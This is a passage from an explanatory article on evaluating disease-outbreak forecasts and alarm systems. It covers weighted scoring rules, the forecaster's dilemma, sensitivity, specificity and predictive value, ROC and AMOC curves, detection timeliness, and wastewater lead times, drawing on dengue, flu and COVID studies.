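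The results varied widely by place. In Washington state the gains were 44% and 46%. In Florida the new model did worse than both rivals, by 14% and 11%. In Georgia it did 8% worse than the single-place model and 8% better than the naive forecast.

There are three reasons to expect smaller gains in real use. The researchers smoothed the counts with a centred four-week average, and chose four weeks because it gave the lowest slope-weighted errors on the same 42 weeks they used to test the model. They also list the smoothing before the step that cuts off the data at the forecast date. If they worked in that order, the latest inputs included counts from after that date. Finally, an average of the latest four weeks lags further behind a rise than the persistence forecast does, so it's a weak baseline in the weeks that get the most weight.

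However, some evidence suggests that the model found a real signal. For San Diego County, the strongest outside predictor was the number of cases in Illinois 23 to 24 weeks earlier. Of the 29 viral genomes the researchers analysed from the county, 19 belonged to a cluster that they traced to virus circulating in Illinois about six months before.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Even when growth and outbreaks matter most, scoring only the weeks in which they happened rewards forecasters who always predict disaster, as *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows.

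Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 90% chance of 10 cases next week and a 10% chance of 60. If an evaluator scores only weeks with 40 cases or more, a forecast of 10 can never score well, because the evaluator discards every week in which it would be right. The forecaster therefore scores best by reporting 60 every week, however unlikely they think 60 cases are.

Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 events, each the sum of a predictable part and a larger random part. The "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part. The "unconditional" forecaster knew only the long-run average and always predicted it. The "extremist" always added 2.5 standard deviations of the outcomes to the perfect forecast.

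| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all events | Mean squared error, highest 5% of events |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist scores by far the worst over all events but the best on the highest 5%. The same happened when the forecasters gave full probability distributions, scored with the CRPS or the log score. The problem disappears when the predictable part of the outcome is large enough, because a skilled forecaster can then predict the extremes. The problem should therefore be worse for epidemic forecasts four weeks ahead than for those one week ahead.

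This also affects the results for the COVID-19 waves, because Lopez and colleagues defined their phases by what happened in the forecast weeks. Even a good forecast is more likely to have been too low in weeks when cases turned out to rise. In the simulation, the perfect forecaster's 95% intervals would contain 95% of all events but only about 67% of the highest 5%. So some of the fall in coverage during growth comes from selecting weeks by their outcome, but probably not most of it. A growth phase that lasts for many weeks is far less selective than the top 5%, and coverage was poor over all weeks combined, with no team's 50% intervals containing more than 36% of the observations.

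Evaluators can avoid the problem by sorting weeks by what people knew on the day of the forecast, such as whether reported cases had been rising for two weeks. Lerch and colleagues show that sorting by the forecast itself also avoids it. For example, an evaluator could take all the weeks in which a team predicted a steep rise and check how often one followed.

### Does slope weighting fall into the same trap?

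*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) proves that multiplying a score by a weight that depends on the observed value changes which forecast is best. The best forecast under the weighted score is the one that would be best under the original score if each outcome's probability were multiplied by its weight.

Suppose there were 20 cases last week, and a forecaster thinks 10, 20, 30 and 40 are equally likely next week. The honest forecast of the mean is 25. Under slope weighting, outcomes of 10 and 20 have no weight, 30 has a weight of 10 and 40 has a weight of 20. The forecast with the lowest expected weighted error is therefore (10 × 30 + 20 × 40) / 30, or about 37.

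In the worked example, a forecaster who predicts 50 cases every week, and so predicts a permanent outbreak, does very well by this measure:

| | RMSE, all weeks | RMSE, outbreak weeks only | Slope-weighted RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | 10.0 | 13.1 | 17.3 |
| Forecast B | 14.4 | 21.4 | 24.5 |
| 50 cases every week | 28.5 | 13.1 | 16.8 |

The constant forecast has the lowest slope-weighted error and ties with Forecast A for the lowest error over the outbreak weeks. Forecast B has the highest error on both measures because it overshoots the peak, even though it is the only one of the three that responds to the onset in time.

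The mpox weights come from smoothed counts, so the link between a week's weight and its own count is less direct, but it remains. The change in a four-week average depends only on the week that enters and the week that leaves. With a centred average, a week's weight therefore depends on counts one or two weeks later, which nobody knows on the forecast date and which tend to be high when the week's own count is high.

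Craddock and colleagues' model still predicted slightly too few cases in rising weeks, so it did not necessarily win by exaggerating. Its slope-weighted bias was −0.19 cases, against −0.56 for the single-place model and −0.80 for the naive forecast. But even a forecast that is unbiased over the whole year should be too low in weeks chosen because cases rose, so a bias near zero in those weeks could come either from better foresight or from forecasts that run high all year. The unweighted bias over all 42 weeks would help to tell these apart.

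Evaluators could fix the measure by weighting each week by the latest rise known when the forecaster made the prediction. Because that weight can't depend on the outcome, exaggerating would no longer improve a forecaster's score. However, the first week of a rise would get no weight, since no rise was known yet.

### Threshold-weighted scores

There is a way to emphasise outbreaks without choosing weeks in hindsight. The threshold-weighted CRPS, which Gneiting and Ranjan proposed in 2011 and Lerch and colleagues tested in their simulation, is the ordinary CRPS with the sum restricted to possible counts at or above a chosen threshold r:

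Threshold-weighted CRPS = ∫ w(x) (F(x) − 1(x ≥ y))² dx, where w(x) is 1 if x is at least r and 0 otherwise

The weight depends on x, the possible count, and not on y, the count that occurred, so every week stays in the average. A forecaster who gives an outbreak a high probability in a week that turns out quiet gets a worse score, because the formula still includes the probabilities above the threshold. The score is proper because it is a weighted sum of Brier scores, each of them proper, and the evaluator fixed the weights in advance.

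In the simulation, with the threshold at the top 5% of outcomes, the extremist again came last, scoring 0.575 against 0.018 for the perfect forecaster and 0.019 for the unconditional forecaster. The tiny gap between the last two scores shows how little information rare events leave for telling two reasonable forecasters apart. Lerch and colleagues found that, in most of their simulations, statistical tests based on weighted scores were no better at detecting the better forecaster than tests based on ordinary scores. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) argues in reply that weighted scores do help when a forecast is good in the region of interest and poor elsewhere, because an ordinary score would mix its performance in the two regions.

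Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious equivalent for forecasts that give a single number. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) offers one. It splits an ordinary error score into parts for different ranges of outcomes and averages each part over all events. For the absolute error, the part above a threshold is the error that remains after raising every forecast and count below the threshold to the threshold. With a threshold of 40, a forecast of 20 in a week with 60 cases is raised to 40, so the error is 20.

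By this measure, Forecast A has an average error of 3.8 cases, Forecast B 7.5, and the constant forecast of 50 cases 10.6. The constant forecast, which always predicts an outbreak, now ranks last, mainly because of its errors in the nine weeks without one.

But this score emphasises high counts, and an outbreak starts with low ones. The forecast that stayed at 10 through weeks 4 and 5 has a threshold-weighted error of zero, because the count in week 5 only just reaches the threshold of 40. Lowering the threshold to 20 raises its error to 1.3, still below Forecast A's 6.3 and Forecast B's 8.1, because it is exact in every other week.

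## Turning forecasts into alarms: sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

An official deciding whether to warn the public needs a yes or a no. Getting that answer from a forecast requires an outbreak threshold, which defines what counts as an outbreak, and a trigger, which is the predicted count or probability at which an alarm goes out. Evaluators can then compare the alarms with what happened. Changing either the threshold or the trigger can change the score a great deal, even if the forecast stays the same.

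Lowe, Gasparrini and colleagues (2018), in *Nonlinear and delayed impacts of climate on dengue risk in Barbados*, turned forecasts into outbreak alarms using 17 years of monthly dengue counts. They predicted each year's counts from the season, the minimum temperature and a rainfall index, using a model fitted to the other 16 years. The outbreak threshold for each calendar month was the 75th percentile of that month's counts in those other years. For every month they predicted, they drew 1,000 possible counts from the model's probability distribution and calculated the exceedance probability, which is the share of those counts above the threshold. They set the alarm trigger at an exceedance probability of 30%.

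An official with only a point forecast would normally raise an alarm when the forecast reaches the outbreak threshold. If the forecast is a median, this means raising an alarm when the chance of an outbreak is about 50% or higher, because the count is as likely to fall above the median as below it. Lowe and colleagues used a 30% trigger for Barbados, so a month with a 40% chance of an outbreak would set off an alarm there but not under the median rule. They chose 30% because it gave the best balance of sensitivity and specificity on the same months they then scored, which probably makes the results look slightly better than they should.

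### Setting the outbreak threshold

Many countries monitor dengue with an endemic channel, the range of case counts a health department expects at a given time of year. *Endemic Channel Parametrization in Dengue Surveillance* traces the method to Bortman in 1999. The upper limit is often the mean count from past years plus two standard deviations.

Suppose a district reported 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 cases in the same week of the last five years. The mean is 12 and the standard deviation 3.2, so a threshold of two standard deviations above the mean is about 18. If the last of those years had an outbreak, with 60 cases instead of 16, the threshold would be 65, and the next outbreak would be much harder to notice. Vietnam therefore leaves outbreak years out of the calculation, but *Probabilistic seasonal dengue forecasting in Vietnam* notes that the choice of which years to exclude is often arbitrary.

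A percentile avoids most of this problem, since the 75th percentile of the five counts is 14 with or without the outbreak. It is also a much lower threshold than two standard deviations above the mean. If counts followed a bell curve, the 75th percentile would be only about 0.7 standard deviations above the mean, while two standard deviations would be about the 98th percentile. Puerto Rico uses the 75th percentile of a statistical model fitted to at least 30 years of data. According to *Dengue Outbreak and Response*, this level agrees best with past epidemic classifications and should identify an epidemic about every four years.

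A fixed threshold, like the 40 cases in the worked example, identifies weeks when a disease is common. A moving threshold, like the one in Barbados, changes with the season or as new data arrive, and identifies weeks when the disease is unusually common for the time of year. Where there are normally fewer than ten cases a month, a moving threshold can be so low that a handful of cases sets off an alarm.

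Farrington-type algorithms, which public health agencies use to screen many diseases at once, replace the average with a regression. The original version fits a curve to counts from the same few weeks of earlier years. It allows for a long-term trend and for more scatter than chance would produce, and gives less weight to past weeks that look like outbreaks. The threshold is the upper limit of the range the regression predicts for the current week.

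Bédubourg and Le Strat (2017), in *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks*, ran 21 detection algorithms on the same simulated weekly counts and found false positive rates from 0.7% to 59.9%.

Brady, Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Dengue disease outbreak definitions are implicitly variable*, applied 102 outbreak definitions to monthly dengue counts from Brazil's 27 states. The definitions varied in how they calculated the expected level, whether they left out outbreak years, whether they added one or two standard deviations, and how many months had to exceed the threshold. Two definitions could differ by as many as 10 outbreaks over nine years, and could put the onset of a single outbreak seven or eight months apart. Brady and colleagues argue that comparing predictive models requires a fixed definition.

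The threshold that defines an outbreak also affects how good a warning system looks. Santos Silva et al. (2025) used visits to Brazilian primary care clinics to warn of dengue. Their warnings anticipated 48.5% of outbreaks when an outbreak meant 100 cases per 100,000 people, and 68.4% when it meant 300, probably because cases take longer to reach the higher level, so the same warning has more time to come first. But some thresholds give nearly the same result. In *Probabilistic seasonal dengue forecasting in Vietnam*, the forecasts detected 68% of outbreaks when the threshold was the mean plus two standard deviations and 70% when it was the 95th percentile.

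### The four cells

Once a threshold and a trigger are set, each week is a true positive, false positive, true negative or false negative. In *Developing a Time Series Predictive Model for Dengue in Zhongshan, China*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2016) published all four counts for their predictions for 2014. They predicted weekly dengue cases in Zhongshan from the weather and recent cases in nearby Guangzhou, and counted any week with three or more cases as an outbreak.

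| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreak week | 16 (hits) | 1 (miss) |
| Other week | 3 (false alarms) | 32 (correct quiet weeks) |

The usual measures all come from these four numbers:

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Week-level sensitivity | 16 / (16 + 1) | 0.94 |
| Specificity | 32 / (32 + 3) | 0.91 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | 16 / (16 + 3) | 0.84 |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | 32 / (32 + 1) | 0.97 |
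| Accuracy | (16 + 32) / 52 | 0.92 |

Sensitivity is the share of outbreak weeks with an alarm, and specificity is the share of outbreak-free weeks without one. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of weeks with an alarm in which an outbreak occurred, and negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of weeks without an alarm in which none occurred. An official who receives an alarm wants to know how often alarms are correct, which is the PPV.

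The Matthews correlation combines all four cells into one number:

Matthews correlation = (hits × quiet weeks − misses × false alarms) / √[(hits + misses) × (hits + false alarms) × (quiet weeks + misses) × (quiet weeks + false alarms)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two series of ones and zeros, one for outbreaks and one for alarms. A 1 means perfect agreement, and a 0 means the alarms were unrelated to the outbreaks. For Zhongshan it is (512 − 3) / √(17 × 19 × 33 × 35), or 0.83.

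Mistakes are hard to spot when researchers publish the rates without the four counts. For Barbados, Lowe and colleagues reported a hit rate (sensitivity) of 90%, a false alarm rate of 31% and 86% of months classified correctly. They equate the false alarm rate with one minus specificity, but then 86% could be right only if about 80% of months were outbreak months, far too many for a threshold at the 75th percentile. If 31% was instead the share of alarms that were false, the three figures are consistent, with outbreaks in about 28% of months. The figures for their baseline model, which used only the season, also imply between 28% and 29%. So the PPV was probably 0.69 and the specificity about 0.84, higher than the 0.69 implied by the paper's definition.

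Jain, Sontisirikit and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of dengue outbreaks based on disease surveillance, meteorological and socio-economic data*, reported a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 57% for dengue forecasts in Bangkok, measured against a moving threshold. These rates imply that 29 of 36 months were outbreak months, which is hard to believe for a threshold two standard deviations above the mean. They may have swapped the two classes by mistake, in which case the sensitivity was 57%.

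### Why accuracy fails when outbreaks are rare

Accuracy, the share of weeks classified correctly, is easy to understand, but it can be high even for a forecaster who never raises an alarm. If 5% of weeks are outbreak weeks, that forecaster is right 95% of the time.

Singh, Iderus and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Dengue Surveillance Thresholds in Malaysia*, tested alarms that went out when the national dengue count exceeded the mean for that week over three earlier years by more than some multiple of the standard deviation. Because the alarms used the current week's count, this was detection rather than forecasting, but the scoring is the same. They separately defined an outbreak week as one in which cases had risen two weeks in a row and by at least 10% in total. Of 260 weeks, 42 met this definition.

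They also tested an improved rule that calculated the threshold on a logarithmic scale and required more cases than in the previous week. The Matthews correlations below are calculated from their published rates.

| Rule | Multiplier | Week-level sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| Original | 1 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
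| Original | 2 | 0.26 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Improved | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| Improved | 1 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| Improved | 2 | 0.23 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| Never raise an alarm | – | 0 | 1 | 0.84 | – |

Every version of the original rule is less accurate than never raising an alarm. The most accurate rule in the table misses more than three quarters of the outbreak weeks. Singh and colleagues therefore chose the multiplier with the highest Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one), which was 0.5. The Matthews correlation is highest at a multiplier of 1, though its values for the improved rule hardly differ.

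The improved rule benefited somewhat from the definition of an outbreak. Cases have always risen in an outbreak week, so requiring a rise before raising an alarm removes false alarms and should lose hardly any hits. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap may have favoured their method.

Other published accuracy figures should also be compared with the accuracy of never raising an alarm. In *Probabilistic seasonal dengue forecasting in Vietnam*, the forecasts were right 72.5% of the time with the 95th percentile as the outbreak threshold. Areed, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *A district-level ensemble model to enhance dengue prediction and control*, used the same percentile for the Mekong Delta and were right 69% of the time three months ahead. Both beat a simple seasonal model, which was right 61.3% and 58% of the time, respectively. A 95th-percentile threshold should make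 outbreaks rare, and unless they filled more than a quarter of the months, never raising an alarm would have been right more often than either forecast.

The Brier score, which both studies also used, is similarly hard to compare across thresholds or places without a baseline, because it depends on how common outbreaks are. If outbreaks occur in 5% of months, a forecaster who gives a 5% chance every month scores about 0.05 (lower is better). If they occur in 25% of months, giving a 25% chance every month scores 0.19, although neither forecaster knows anything about the particular month. In Vietnam the scores were best in the northern provinces, where dengue is usually absent, but when the researchers analysed costs, they found that the forecasts had no value there.

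### How the base rate changes the meaning of an alarm

PPV depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all weeks that are outbreak weeks. The formula is:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Suppose an alarm system has a week-level sensitivity of 0.82 and a specificity of 0.76, and runs for 1,000 weeks:

| Base rate | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct quiet weeks | PPV | NPV |
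|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 320 | 70 | 146 | 464 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 82 | 18 | 216 | 684 | 0.28 | 0.97 |
| 5% | 41 | 9 | 228 | 722 | 0.15 | 0.99 |

The system separates outbreak weeks from quiet weeks equally well in all three rows. When 39% of weeks are outbreak weeks, about two in three alarms are real. At 5%, fewer than one in six alarms are real, because there are many more quiet weeks in which a false alarm can occur. The system would need a specificity of about 0.96 for half of its alarms to be real at that rate.

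Most alarms can be false even when specificity is very high. *Assessing 3 Outbreak Detection Algorithms in an Electronic Syndromic Surveillance System* gives results for Peruvian navy sites from 2009 to 2011. At one site the algorithms averaged 100% sensitivity and 97.4% specificity, but only 20% PPV. One real alarm and four false ones in three years of weekly reports would give those figures.

A test period with many outbreaks therefore makes PPV look better than it will be in ordinary use. In Zhongshan, 17 of the 52 weeks of 2014 were outbreak weeks, but over the ten years to 2014 only about one week in ten had any local dengue. At a base rate of 10%, with the same sensitivity and specificity, PPV would fall from 0.84 to 0.55, so nearly half the alarms would be false.

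Few researchers report positive predictive value (PPV). *Forecasting and Early Warning Systems for Dengue Outbreaks* (Costa, Costa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 articles on dengue prediction. Six used RMSE, four used sensitivity and specificity, and one used PPV. Readers can calculate PPV from sensitivity and specificity if they know the base rate where they intend to use the system.

A system with a low PPV can still be useful. The rule that Singh and colleagues chose had a PPV of 0.35, and they recommend treating its alarms as a reason to investigate rather than as confirmation of an outbreak. How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how much harm they do compared with missed outbreaks.

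### Scoring the worked example by week

In the worked example, an outbreak week has 40 or more cases. Suppose a forecast of 40 or more triggers an alarm. Forecast A, which repeats last week's count, raises alarms for weeks 6 to 12. Forecast B raises them for weeks 5 to 11, which are exactly the outbreak weeks.

| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct quiet weeks | Week-level sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | Matthews correlation |
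|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Forecast B | 7 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Forecast A had a sensitivity of 86%, but the one outbreak week it missed was week 5, the onset, which matters most for early warning. A forecast that caught weeks 5 to 10 and missed only week 11, when the outbreak was nearly over, would have the same sensitivity, because the four cells count right and wrong weeks but don't show which weeks they were.

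The scores also depend on the definition of an outbreak week. Under the Malaysian definition, only weeks 5, 6 and 7 would qualify, because cases stop rising after that. Forecast A's PPV would fall from 0.86 to 0.29 and Forecast B's from 1.00 to 0.43, because their alarms for later weeks would now count as false.

### Changing the trigger: ROC curves and AUC

The trigger doesn't have to equal the outbreak threshold. Lowering it tends to catch more outbreak weeks and raise more false alarms. For Forecast A:

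| Alarm when the forecast reaches | Week-level sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | Alarm for week 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cases | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.70 | yes |
| 40 cases | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.86 | no |
| 50 cases | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 | no |

So even the persistence forecast can flag the onset if officials act on a forecast of 20 cases. That threshold also produces three false alarms, all in the weeks just after the outbreak.

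A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the false positive rate (one minus specificity) for every possible trigger. The curve for a useless forecast follows the diagonal, because lowering the trigger raises both rates equally. The curve for a good forecast rises steeply towards the top left corner, where sensitivity is 1 and there are no false alarms. Lowe and colleagues chose their 30% trigger because its point on the curve was nearest to that corner.

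The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of outbreak weeks from other weeks. It is the probability that a randomly chosen outbreak week had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-outbreak week, counting ties as half. In Barbados, the AUC was 0.90 for the climate model and 0.75 for the baseline model. Zhang and colleagues found that the AUC varied with the outbreak threshold, from 0.94 for weeks with at least one case to 0.97 for weeks with three or more.

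AUC is useful for comparing forecasts before anyone has agreed on a trigger, but it is a weak guide to early warning. Forecast A is simply a week late, yet its AUC is 0.95, against 1.00 for Forecast B. AUC also does not depend on the base rate, so a system with a high AUC can still have a low PPV. It also includes performance at triggers that no health department would use, such as one that raises an alarm in half of all quiet weeks.

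### Counting weeks or counting outbreaks

Evaluators can also count whole outbreaks instead of weeks. Outbreak-level sensitivity is the share of outbreaks for which an alarm went out at some point. Suppose a third forecaster in the worked example raises an alarm for week 5 and then never again:

| | Week-level sensitivity | Outbreak-level sensitivity | Alarm for the onset? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | 86% | 100% | no |
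| Forecast B | 100% | 100% | yes |
| Alarm for week 5 only | 14% | 100% | yes |

The third forecaster has by far the lowest week-level sensitivity, despite giving the warning that officials needed. All three have the same outbreak-level sensitivity, because that metric counts an alarm as a success whether it comes in the second week of an outbreak or the sixth.

*Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* compares methods for finding outbreaks in daily counts of symptoms. A newer version of the Farrington algorithm had the highest sensitivity when measured by day. An algorithm called RAMMIE had the lowest because it raised alarms less consistently once an outbreak was under way, but it detected more of the outbreaks, typically two or three days earlier. The Farrington version adds up counts over several days, so it reacts more slowly but raises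 alarms more consistently afterwards.

One remedy is to count only the outbreaks detected by a deadline. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* evaluates methods that monitor a mosquito-borne disease in Western Australia by adding up the excess of cases over the expected number. The best method detected every outbreak, but only 60% of them within the first seven days.

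The number of false alarms also depends on whether evaluators count weeks or outbreaks. In Singapore in 2011, dengue cases exceeded the epidemic threshold from week 27 to week 31. According to *Forecast of Dengue Incidence Using Temperature and Rainfall*, the forecast flagged all five weeks and also week 32. One of the six weekly alarms was therefore false, but if evaluators count outbreaks, the forecast gave one correct alarm that lasted a week too long, which most health departments would hardly mind. Forecast A's false alarm in week 12 is of the same kind.

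Counting outbreaks requires rules about where one ends and the next begins, and about which alarm belongs to which outbreak. *Alarm Variables for Dengue Outbreaks* (Bowman, Tejeda and colleagues, 2016) counts an outbreak as starting after two consecutive weeks above the threshold and ending after two consecutive weeks below it. The paper reports no specificity or negative predictive value, because it is hard to say how many separate non-outbreaks a quiet year contains.

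In one study in Mexico, a rise in probable dengue cases predicted outbreaks of hospitalised cases with an outbreak-level sensitivity of 93% and a PPV of 83%. An alarm counted as correct if an outbreak followed within 1 to 12 weeks. The researchers had planned a window of 1 to 4 weeks but widened it because there were too few alarms, and several alarms before the same outbreak could all count as correct. With a window that wide, an alarm is quite likely to be correct by chance. If outbreaks in a district began every 24 weeks, an alarm sent on a random date would have an even chance of being correct.

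## How early an alarm comes

An alarm can be correct and still come too late to use. Henríquez, Báez and colleagues (2026) write in *Forecasting Seasonal Peaks of Pediatric Respiratory Infections Using an Alert-Based Model* that children's hospitals in Santiago, Chile, would ideally know the date of the winter peak in respiratory admissions more than a month ahead, because they need that long to arrange staff and beds. A forecast that gave the exact date only three days ahead would be perfectly accurate but of little help to them.

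In the worked example, Forecast A first reaches 40 cases for week 6, which the forecaster can issue only after officials have counted week 5's cases. By then the official count has also reached 40, so anyone who reads the weekly report knows as much as the forecaster. Forecast B's alarm goes out a week earlier, when the latest count is only 20.

### Measures of delay

Lead time is the time from an alarm to the outbreak's onset, and it suits systems that predict outbreaks. Time to detection is the time from the onset to the first alarm during the outbreak, and it suits systems that only detect outbreaks already under way. Both depend on the date chosen for the onset. If that date is the end of week 5, when officials first have an outbreak week on record, Forecast B has a lead time of one week and Forecast A has none.

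Some evaluators count cases instead of days, because a week's delay matters more in a short outbreak than in a long one. The outbreak in the worked example has 390 cases in weeks 5 to 11, and 40 of them, about 10%, occur before Forecast A's alarm.

Slow reporting adds to the delay. If counts arrive a week late, the persistence forecast has to repeat the count from two weeks before the target week. If they arrive two weeks late, it has to repeat the count from three weeks before. The last two rows below assume that the weeks before the record began also had 10 cases each.

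| | Alarm issued after | Lead time | Outbreak cases before the alarm | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast B | week 4 | 1 week | 0% | 0.59 |
| Forecast A | week 5 | none | 10% | 0.80 |
| Forecast A, counts one week late | week 6 | −1 week | 26% | 0.28 |
| Forecast A, counts two weeks late | week 7 | −2 weeks | 44% | −0.41 |

A long delay lowers R-squared if it affects the whole curve. One extra week reduces R-squared from 0.80 to 0.28, and two reduce it to below zero. But Forecast B, which gives the earliest alarm in the table, has a lower R-squared than Forecast A.

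An average time to detection has a flaw of its own, which is that an outbreak nobody detected has no detection time. Suppose one system detects ten outbreaks, five of them after two days and five after eight, and a rival detects only the first five, also after two days. The averages are five days and two days, so the rival looks much faster although it never detected anything sooner. The timeliness score avoids this:

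Timeliness score = 1 − (time from onset to detection) / (length of the outbreak)

A missed outbreak scores zero. If all ten outbreaks lasted 12 days, the first system scores 0.58 and the rival 0.42.

### Delay against false alarms

The activity monitoring operating characteristic (AMOC) curve is like an ROC curve, but with detection delay in place of sensitivity. For each trigger, it plots how late the first alarm comes against the false alarm rate.

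With a trigger of 20 cases, Forecast A flags the onset without delay but raises three false alarms. A trigger of 40 delays the alarm by one week and raises one false alarm, and a trigger of 50 delays it by two weeks and raises none. Forecast B flags the onset with no false alarms at any trigger from 40 to 60. Lowering B's trigger to 30 would flag week 4, which the usual scoring counts as a false alarm, though an official would probably welcome the alert.

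Texier and colleagues (2019), in *Using decision fusion methods to improve outbreak detection in disease surveillance*, measured this trade-off on simulated data. They built 20 series of daily counts, each 20 years long, by adding outbreaks to a steady background that averaged between 1 and 30 cases a day. The outbreaks had 10, 30, 50 or 100 cases, lasted 12 days and followed the shape of a real norovirus outbreak. About a tenth of all days were outbreak days. Six standard detection algorithms then made a yes-or-no decision for each day.

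The researchers tested whether combining the six decisions would beat the best single algorithm. They tried two kinds of vote and three methods that learned how much to rely on each algorithm from a separate five years of simulated data. The table shows two of the single algorithms (EWMA, which uses a moving average weighted towards recent days, and Farrington) and three of the combinations. The researchers calculated PPV by day.

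| Method | Outbreaks detected | PPV | Average days to detection | Cases before detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWMA | 89% | 37% | 5.28 | 41% |
| Farrington | 86% | 51% | 5.23 | 46% |
| Majority vote | 82% | 61% | 5.30 | 49% |
| Logistic regression | 65% | 90% | 7.15 | 59% |
| Bayesian network | 66% | 90% | 6.75 | 60% |

The learned combinations made alarms far more trustworthy, but they detected fewer outbreaks and took one and a half to two days longer than Farrington, which is a lot in an outbreak that lasts 12 days. The delay probably comes from waiting for the algorithms to agree. In one of the simulated settings, an EWMA alarm alone raised the Bayesian network's estimated probability of an outbreak to 5.4%, far below the 50% that the researchers required. When a second algorithm, CUSUM, also raised an alarm, the probability rose to 96.8%.

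Texier and colleagues recommend the Bayesian network and consider it at least equal to the best single algorithm. Its PPV is much better, but its area under the AMOC curve, where higher is better, was 0.81, compared with 0.87 for both EWMA and Farrington. The recommendation is therefore weaker for anyone who mainly cares about speed. A trigger below 50% would presumably have made its alarms earlier but lowered its PPV.

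How far the outbreak stood out from the usual number of cases mattered at least as much as the method. When 100 extra cases arrived on top of one a day, all eleven methods detected every outbreak, after 8% to 18% of its cases had occurred. When 10 extra cases arrived on top of three a day, EWMA still detected 98% of outbreaks, but only after 47% of their cases had occurred and with a PPV of 25%. Logistic regression had a PPV of 96% but detected only 29% of outbreaks.

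### Detected, but not in time

Timely sensitivity is the share of outbreaks that a system detects within a set window around their onset. Ganser, Thiébaut and Buckeridge (2022) introduced it in *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection* to evaluate HealthMap and Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), which both look for outbreaks mainly in online news. EIOS is a World Health Organization (WHO) platform that pools HealthMap with other sources. The researchers compared the systems' weekly numbers of flu reports in 24 countries with FluNet, the WHO's record of laboratory-confirmed influenza. They used data from 2013 to 2019 for HealthMap and from late 2017 for EIOS.

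HealthMap and EIOS detected 175 of 238 outbreaks (74%) at some point, but only 22 (9%) within two weeks before or after onset. HealthMap detected no outbreaks within that window in 12 of the countries, and EIOS detected none in 19. In 15 countries, less than half of the outbreak remained, on average, when EIOS's signal appeared. Outbreak-level sensitivity alone doesn't show these delays, so it would have made both systems look quite useful.

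Timely sensitivity counts a signal more than two weeks before an outbreak's onset as a failure. In the United States, HealthMap detected every outbreak, with 94% of the outbreak still to come on average, yet its timely sensitivity was only 29%. Those figures are hard to reconcile unless some of its signals came that early. Ganser and colleagues excluded such signals to avoid crediting false alarms. They allowed signals up to two weeks after the onset because official flu reports usually lag by more than that, so a signal in the second week could still have been the first that officials received.

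Seasonal flu is also a hard test for systems that depend on news, because journalists have little reason to report an epidemic that comes every winter. Ganser and colleagues expect these systems to do better on diseases such as Ebola.

But the test was generous in how it dated the epidemics. For both the news reports and the laboratory counts, the researchers used a statistical method that searches a complete series for points where its average shifts. Someone watching HealthMap at the time would have seen a few extra articles and had to wait for later weeks' reports to learn whether they marked a shift. So even some of the 22 timely detections may not have been possible in real time.

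### How much warning wastewater gives

The same doubt applies to wastewater, probably the most widely discussed source of early warning since the pandemic. Infected people shed virus into sewage, often before they feel ill enough to see a doctor, so the amount of virus at a treatment plant should rise before cases and admissions do. *Wastewater-Based Surveillance of SARS-CoV-2 for Early Warning of COVID-19 Infection Dynamics* reports that published estimates of the lead over reported cases range from roughly 1 to 28 days.

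Part of that range comes from what researchers compare wastewater with. *Wastewater surveillance as an early warning indicator for norovirus* reports that in British Columbia, norovirus in wastewater rose about two weeks before norovirus hospital admissions, but at the same time as emergency department visits or a week after them. A health department that already tracks emergency visits would gain no time from monitoring wastewater.

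The length of the lead also depends on how onset is defined. *Early detection of pertussis related activity by wastewater surveillance* reports that whooping cough bacteria in the wastewater of Osaka, Japan, crossed a threshold 15 weeks before reported cases did, but other reasonable definitions gave leads from 4 to 16 weeks. *Wastewater Monitoring During the COVID-19 Pandemic in the Veneto Region, Italy* compared peaks instead and found that viral peaks came 5.2 days before peaks in cases on average. A lead at the peak may help a hospital manager judge when pressure will ease, but it doesn't guarantee a lead at the onset.

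The evidence that wastewater gives early warning of influenza and respiratory syncytial virus is mixed. *Methodic aspects of influenza and respiratory syncytial virus detection in raw wastewater* cites some studies that found a lead of around ten days, more that could not confirm a consistent lead, and one in which wastewater lagged the official flu figures by about a week.

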